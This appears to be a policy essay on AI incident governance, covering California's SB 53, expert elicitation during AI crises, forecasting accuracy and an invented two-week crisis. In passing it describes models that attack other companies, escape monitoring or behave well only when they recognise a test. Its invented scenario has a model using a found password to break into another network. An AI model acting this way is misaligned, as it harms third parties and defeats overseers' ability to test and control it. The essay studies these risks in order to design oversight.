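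California concluded that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This was possible because a real attack on another company can fall outside the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can count too, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

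The definition depends heavily on the outcome. If the same models had behaved in the same way and happened to disable a hospital's computers, harming patients, OpenAI would have had to report the incident. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses needs to hear about such incidents whether or not they cause harm. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

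Enforcement has barely begun. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No penalty under the law is publicly known. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) had predicted this kind of difficulty, arguing that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so California's attorney general has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026.

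The federal government may also override the state laws. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a national law that would replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had already dropped an attempt to suspend such laws for ten years. Illinois has meanwhile passed a third law, which, unlike the other two, requires independent audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October, treats all three as enacted, but KPMG (2026) warns that courts or Congress may still displace some of them.

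### The event and the reasons

A regulator can learn from an incident report what happened, but not necessarily why people decided to keep a model running or stop it. Under SB 53, a developer has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to state who decided how to respond, how likely they thought harm was or whether anyone objected. The law also requires large developers to describe in advance how they will make such decisions and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Readers can compare those plans with what happened, but they still have to guess why people made the decisions they did.

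The European code requires more. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, how the developer made the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it. After a serious incident, the developer must describe the chain of events, its response and the root cause.

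This is the closest any of these rules comes to a proper decision record. It would have been useful in several of the cases of 2025 and 2026. When OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, such a report could have shown how the company weighed its testers' doubts against the good trial results. But the code requires reasons mainly when a developer goes ahead, and it covers decisions to ignore an alarm on a model already in use in less detail. Most of the detail goes to the AI Office, not the public. The code also doesn't require each expert's estimate, so a company could describe a divided panel as "input from internal experts".

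### Protecting decisions made in good faith

People who expect to be punished for any decision that turns out badly have a reason not to write down their doubts. If an engineer records a 5% chance of disaster, the manager goes ahead, and the disaster happens, that record becomes the prosecution's best evidence. One possible answer is to protect people who decided honestly and carefully based on what they knew at the time.

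Other fields protect people who make honest mistakes. American courts generally don't second-guess company directors who made an informed decision in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A pilot in the United States who accidentally breaks a rule and promptly reports it to a system run by NASA usually escapes a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime. SB 53 gives AI developers a narrow protection of this kind. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk doesn't break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

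The objection is that a pilot is on board the aircraft, whereas an AI developer profits from continuing while other people may bear most of the harm. Courts don't protect directors who have that kind of personal stake in a decision. Good faith is also easy to claim afterwards. A broad protection could therefore excuse the careless decisions that liability is supposed to prevent.

A narrower protection seems worth having, one that would cover individual advisers and decision-makers only if they had recorded their estimates, reasons and objections before they knew the result. It would not cover anyone who hid evidence or punished dissent. The company would still have to compensate people it harmed. Compensation and punishment serve different purposes. When White Island Tours went into liquidation, its insurance could pay the victims even though the company could not pay its fine.

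Someone would then have to judge whether a decision had been careful. To reduce outcome bias, reviewers could start with only the record as it stood at the time, and learn the result after writing down their view. This won't work for a famous disaster, but it would for most alerts inside a company. Reviewers could also examine a random sample of decisions that turned out well. If anyone had reviewed the Whakaari tours after 2016 in this way, the absence of victims would have been much less reassuring.

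New Zealand also has a review that does not assign blame, the coroner's inquest into the Whakaari deaths. It aims to establish what happened and recommend improvements, and it cannot decide criminal or civil liability (SunLive, *Whakaari eruption coronial inquest to begin*). At the hearings in September 2026, a former tour operator said he probably would not have continued after the 2016 eruption if he had understood then what he knows now, according to Tourism Ticker. People may speak this candidly only when nobody can use their words to convict them. But his admission came almost seven years after the deaths. AI developers replace their models within months, so a review on that timescale would describe systems that nobody still uses.

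*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, favoured "trust but verify". Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm, notes that the state could set up a public registry of AI incidents on this model, like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Researchers could use a registry to compare many cases, which a single investigation doesn't allow, but they could study the reasons for decisions only if developers had to submit them.

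The value of an independent review depends on the reviewers. The trial judge called the two independent audits of White Island Tours worthless. In AI, the people with enough knowledge to review a developer often go on to work for one. One writer of the Carnegie study of SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer has joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports, which may help that office understand what developers send it.

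## What would a fast procedure for an AI crisis look like?

There is no public record of anyone using a scored expert elicitation during an AI incident. Anyone planning one would have to piece together a procedure from volcanic crises, forecasting studies and a few elicitations of AI risk held outside emergencies. Scoring the experts is the hardest part. Volcanologists can take seed questions from many past eruptions, but AI experts have few past incidents to use, and the models they study change every few months.

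### Can experts on AI be scored?

Researchers have scored many forecasts of AI progress, and most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts related to threats facing humanity. They included subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good forecasting record. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those concerned how well AI models would do on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

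These four misses are weaker evidence than they seem. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about one chance in 30,000 that all four results would occur. But faster progress raises every test score at once, so a single mistake may have affected all four forecasts. As with Calleo's related seed questions, more questions of the same kind would add only limited evidence.

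Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a larger and less select group of 421 people, most of whom came through a newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. They did well on most of the five tests they forecast, but expected too little progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, which is close to what a developer must judge when a model may have crossed a capability threshold. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three areas.

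*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. A few forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very fast progress, a figure they later raised to 75%.

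Most of these results concern people's best guesses, but calibration depends on how wide their ranges are. The computer scientist Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. The readers weren't chosen for their expertise, but most experts in other fields are overconfident too.

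The best evidence on forecasts of danger comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. About 7% of the internet-only group and 5% of the group with AI completed all three main tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted them.

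| What people forecast | Typical forecast | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025 | 40% | 41% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September | Todd |
| Novices who complete the laboratory tasks with AI's help | 27% | 5% | Parry and colleagues |

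Forecasters often underestimated how well models would do on tests, but in this trial they overestimated how much a model would help a person at a laboratory bench. Superforecasters had been the worst at predicting AI progress, but they came closest on the laboratory trial, with a median forecast of 16% for the group with AI, compared with the virologists' 40%. Weighting forecasters by how well they predicted test results could therefore give the most weight to the wrong people when the question is how much AI helps in a laboratory. The groups in the trial were small, though, and the differences between them might be partly luck.

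Parry and colleagues came closer than anyone else to a scored elicitation of AI risk. They ranked forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, then looked at the best 15's estimates for a much larger danger, a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The best 15 gave a median probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7% among the best 15, and from 0.005% to 1% in the whole group. Scoring therefore changed the median a little but left most of the disagreement. The estimates moved closer together after people had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, which suggests that new evidence and an exchange of views may reduce disagreement more than weighting forecasters by their scores.

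The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion, since people who did well on its short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to skilled forecasters.

Other elicitations of AI risk have not tested accuracy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 experts, who qualified through work experience or publications. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers used the IDEA protocol and asked each expert to give a written reason for every estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against smaller businesses.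 The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers measured whether the answers were coherent, but acknowledged that all the experts might be far from the truth.

A developer can therefore score experts on AI, but nobody has shown that the scores identify who is right about a new danger. The developer could reasonably give everyone equal weight and use the scores mainly to identify people whose ranges almost never contain the answer.

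### Seed questions that go stale

An AI developer has an advantage over a volcano observatory because it produces new facts every week that outsiders don't know and can turn them into seed questions. The examples and lifetimes below are untested suggestions.

| Source of the question | Example | How long it might stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test results | How many of 200 hacking tasks did the new model complete? | Weeks, until the company publishes the result |
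| Past alerts | How many of last quarter's 120 urgent alerts were real? | About six months, or until the monitoring system changes |
| Trials still under way | How many novices will complete a laboratory task? | Months, but there are few such trials |
| Past incidents | How many hours passed before staff noticed the fault? | Years, unless experts remember the news reports |

A seed question is useless once the experts know the answer. An expert's score can also go out of date if the models change enough that her experience no longer applies. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 41% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026. By the autumn, an expert still relying on her idea from the previous winter of what was hard for AI would have been badly wrong. A developer should therefore probably score experts only on answers from the past year. With five new questions a month, a panel would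 have the recommended 15 after three months.

The questions should also cover different subjects, so that one surprise doesn't affect all the answers. If there are only a few questions on each subject, it may be better to give each expert one overall score rather than one per subject. In the language-model experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, a single set of weights was slightly more accurate than separate weights for each subject when each subject had five seed questions, and slightly less accurate when each had 50.

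Experts seem willing to make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers who are asked for forecasts that often. A developer or government could recruit from such a panel, though members' answers about company valuations would reveal little about who can judge a security alert.

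### Could AI models answer the questions instead?

AI models could be useful in a crisis because they can answer within minutes at any hour. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters. The humans were ahead by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs was about 12 points behind the humans, so the choice of programs mattered a great deal.

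These were general forecasting questions, and there is less evidence about AI risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which examines whether language models can replace a panel of experts, cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of future scenarios agreed only moderately with people's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, also warns of circular reasoning, because the models giving the estimates are built in much the same way as the model under investigation. A capable model might even slant its answers.

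AI models could still help check the wording of questions, or give a first estimate while the organisers call people. It would be sensible to use models from other developers and to show their answers separately from the experts'.

### Where the comparison with volcanoes breaks down

AI experts may have to judge a kind of accident that has never happened. They can split it into smaller steps, as the scientists on Montserrat did with large questions. Researchers who model AI-assisted cyberattacks ask about the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage that would follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds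 about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one skill decides all five. Organisers can avoid this error by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have.

Another difference is that the people who know an AI model best usually work for the company that sells it. Workshop participants noted that few people understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, so excluding the company's staff would lose much of the available knowledge. A better way to handle their conflict of interest might be to have somebody outside the company choose the panel and report the insiders' and outsiders' answers separately. If the company's engineers say 0.5% and the outsiders say 5%, the engineers may know something reassuring, and the organisers can ask them what it is.

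Secrecy is harder to deal with because the evidence about a dangerous model may include a working method of attack, while a record of earthquakes doesn't help anybody cause an eruption. The panel's members would need security checks and confidentiality agreements long before a crisis, because there would be no time to arrange them during one. The agreements should let members publish their probabilities and any dissent even when they can't publish the evidence. Otherwise, the public would have to trust the company's summary of the experts' views.

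Unlike a volcano, a model might also behave differently because it is being tested, as Somani and colleagues warn. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability of danger to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 6%. Organisers could ask the experts how likely it is that the model recognised the test. They could also give more weight to records of what the model did in ordinary use, where it had less reason to suspect a test.

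Finally, attackers read warnings too. If a company announces that its model can find a certain kind of software flaw, criminals may try to make it do so, while defenders start repairing the flaw. The announcement can therefore change the probability it reports. Experts could give two estimates, one assuming the company publishes the finding this week and one assuming it waits. The company could also warn people without revealing the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

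### What existing proposals leave out

Several groups have proposed emergency procedures for AI since 2025. The proposals mostly cover what should trigger a response and who should have the power to act, and contain much less about how experts should estimate the danger.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines what should start the procedure. It argues that current laws often apply only after harm that the developer can't see. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, the thief may have been using the model for months. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The paper proposes a similar rule for a short list of AI incidents: help with chemical, biological, radiological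 or nuclear weapons, stolen weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model.

They tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which suggests that even criteria designed to catch danger early can miss some dangers. They worked through the cases on paper, so the exercise does not show whether people could apply the criteria under pressure.

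*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, proposes that governments respond to an AI crisis with emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. Courts would limit how officials use these powers, and national AI safety institutes would have a formal role in the response instead of only giving advice. The proposals are based partly on the financial crisis of 2008 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, when governments could use existing institutions and trusted experts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, political disputes over expertise made cooperation harder.

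*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) starts from China's general emergency system, which has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. It proposes that developers set capability thresholds in advance and decide what to do at each one. During an emergency, a company could call on outside experts it had already vetted. Afterwards, it would investigate without blaming individuals and rehearse similar cases.

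| Proposal | What starts the response | Who brings people together | Deadline | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Detection criteria that governments and developers still have to agree | Developers, under their own escalation plans | None in the main recommendations | Developers contain the model; governments could require reports |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Conditions set by each government | AI safety institutes and teams from allied countries | None fixed | Governments, which could impose temporary restrictions |
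| Zhang and colleagues | A capability threshold or an incident | The developer, with outside experts on call | Cites legal reporting deadlines, from 24 hours to five days | The developer, under rules that regulators enforce |
| Gomez and colleagues | Three dangers that count before any harm, or severe harm | Not specified | None fixed | Not specified |

The proposals fit together fairly well. Gomez and colleagues provide the clearest triggers, Zhang and colleagues offer the most practical way to find experts, and Wilkinson and colleagues explain how a government could get the power to act while remaining subject to the courts. But the legal deadlines are for reporting an incident, and a company could meet them without deciding anything. A working procedure also needs a deadline for the first estimate of the danger and another for the decision.

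### Two weeks in an invented crisis

The following case and its numbers are invented. Thousands of companies use a developer's model to maintain their software. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the monitoring system reports that the model found a password on one customer's computer and used it to enter another company's network. Nobody knows whether a person told the model to do this.

**Hour 0.** Staff save the logs, the exact version of the model and the customer's instructions, and switch off automatic deletion. One person records observations, such as "the model used the password at 8:41", separately from explanations, such as "the model was trying to finish its task". People can easily repeat an early explanation until everybody treats it as fact.

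**Half an hour later**, the manager on duty cuts off the model's access to outside networks for everyone except a short list of essential customers. She does not wait for the experts, because she can reverse this restriction within minutes if the alert is false.

**Hour 1.** An official at the national AI safety institute starts calling people on a list that the institute and the developer prepared earlier. She needs nine for the panel. If each person has an even chance of being available, a list of 18 gives a 59% chance of reaching nine, and a list of 24 gives a 92% chance. A night-time alert or a public holiday would make this harder, so the list should include people in several time zones. Of the nine who join, three work for the developer, three work for governments and three are independent.

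**Hour 2.** The experts receive two pages of evidence and have 20 minutes to answer three questions privately:

1. How many outside networks has the model entered without permission in the past 30 days? (Give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.)
2. If the developer restores full access today, how likely is it that the model will cause a break-in costing its victims at least $100 million within seven days?
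3. How likely is the same event if the restriction stays in place?

The first question has an answer that staff can find in the logs, so it will later serve as a seed question. The difference between the answers to the second and third shows how much the experts think the restriction helps. Those two questions both specify a time period and a size of loss, to avoid the kind of confusion that arose over the 6% at Whakaari.

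The average answer to the second question is 6%. On the third question, eight experts say 2% or less, but Expert F says 8%, and the average is 1.5%. In the discussion, F explains that the customer whose computer held the password is on the list of essential customers and still has full access, so the restriction won't stop an intruder who controls that customer's account. Nobody else had noticed this. The manager removes the customer from the list, and the experts answer again. F's estimate falls to 2% and the average to about 0.8%.

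**Hour 4.** The developer's head of safety, whom the company chose before the crisis to make this decision, has to choose between full access, the restriction and full withdrawal. The company puts the loss from a serious break-in at $500 million. A week of restriction would cost $4 million, and a week of withdrawal $25 million. Including the remaining risk, the average cost is about $8 million for the restriction, $30 million for full access and $25 million for withdrawal. She keeps the restriction. The organisers also calculated the answers with weights from the stored scores, and these lead to the same choice, so nobody has to argue about the weights. If they had led to different choices, she could have taken the more cautious one for a day while staff collected more evidence.

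She records the decision on one page, with each expert's estimates and F's objection.

**At hour 6,** the developer publishes what it has restricted, what customers should check and when it will publish again. It gives the experts' average estimate and full range for the next seven days, but does not describe how the model got in. The institute publishes the same numbers so people can see that the developer has not changed them.

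**Days 1 to 7.** The panel answers the second and third questions every morning. It also meets immediately if the model enters another network or somebody finds a way around the restriction. On day 4, staff finish searching the logs and find seven break-ins. The panel's pooled range had been 1 to 20, with a median of 3. The organisers score each expert's answer and tell the panel the result, and most experts raise their estimates of the danger.

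**Days 8 to 13.** Staff trace the behaviour to a recent update that rewarded the model for finishing tasks without asking for help. They restore the previous version. Because the model may have recognised their tests, they first run the old version on copies of real customers' work, then give network access to a small group of customers while people watch. The panel's estimate with access restored falls to 0.1%, and the head of safety lifts the restriction in stages.

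On day 14, two reviewers from outside the company read the record in order. After each entry, they write down whether the decision made sense before reading on. They already know how the crisis ended, so this reduces outcome bias but doesn't remove it. They also examine an alert from the same month that staff dismissed and that came to nothing, because the reasoning behind that dismissal may have been worse. The developer publishes their findings, and the organisers add one new seed question to each expert's record.

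### What people have tried and what is conjecture

No organisation is known to have carried out this whole sequence, for a volcano or for an AI model. The evidence for the separate steps varies a great deal:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Restriction within half an hour | OpenAI has a similar rule for pausing, but has not published how well it works |
| Calling experts from a prepared list | Volcanologists and Zhang and colleagues recommend it; untested in an AI emergency |
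| Private answers in 20 minutes | Tested in the exercise on La Réunion, with an imaginary eruption |
| Discussion and a second answer | Used on Montserrat and in studies of AI risk, without such a short deadline |
| Comparing the danger with and without a restriction | The scientists on Montserrat compared ways of moving people; conjecture for an AI model |
| Using stored scores as a check | Conjecture; the laboratory trial shows only that organisers can rank forecasters |
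| A new probability every day | Used at Whakaari in December 2019 |
| Turning answers from the crisis into seed questions | Conjecture, though scientists scored the Montserrat forecasts years later |
| Reviewing the record one entry at a time | Conjecture |

A developer could test most of these steps before a crisis, at little expense. It could take an old alert whose cause staff now know, give the panel only the evidence from the first two hours, and run the procedure under a time limit. A second group could discuss the same evidence in an ordinary meeting and then give its own estimates. After 20 or 30 such alerts, the developer would learn which group's estimates were more accurate, a comparison that nobody made on Montserrat or La Réunion.
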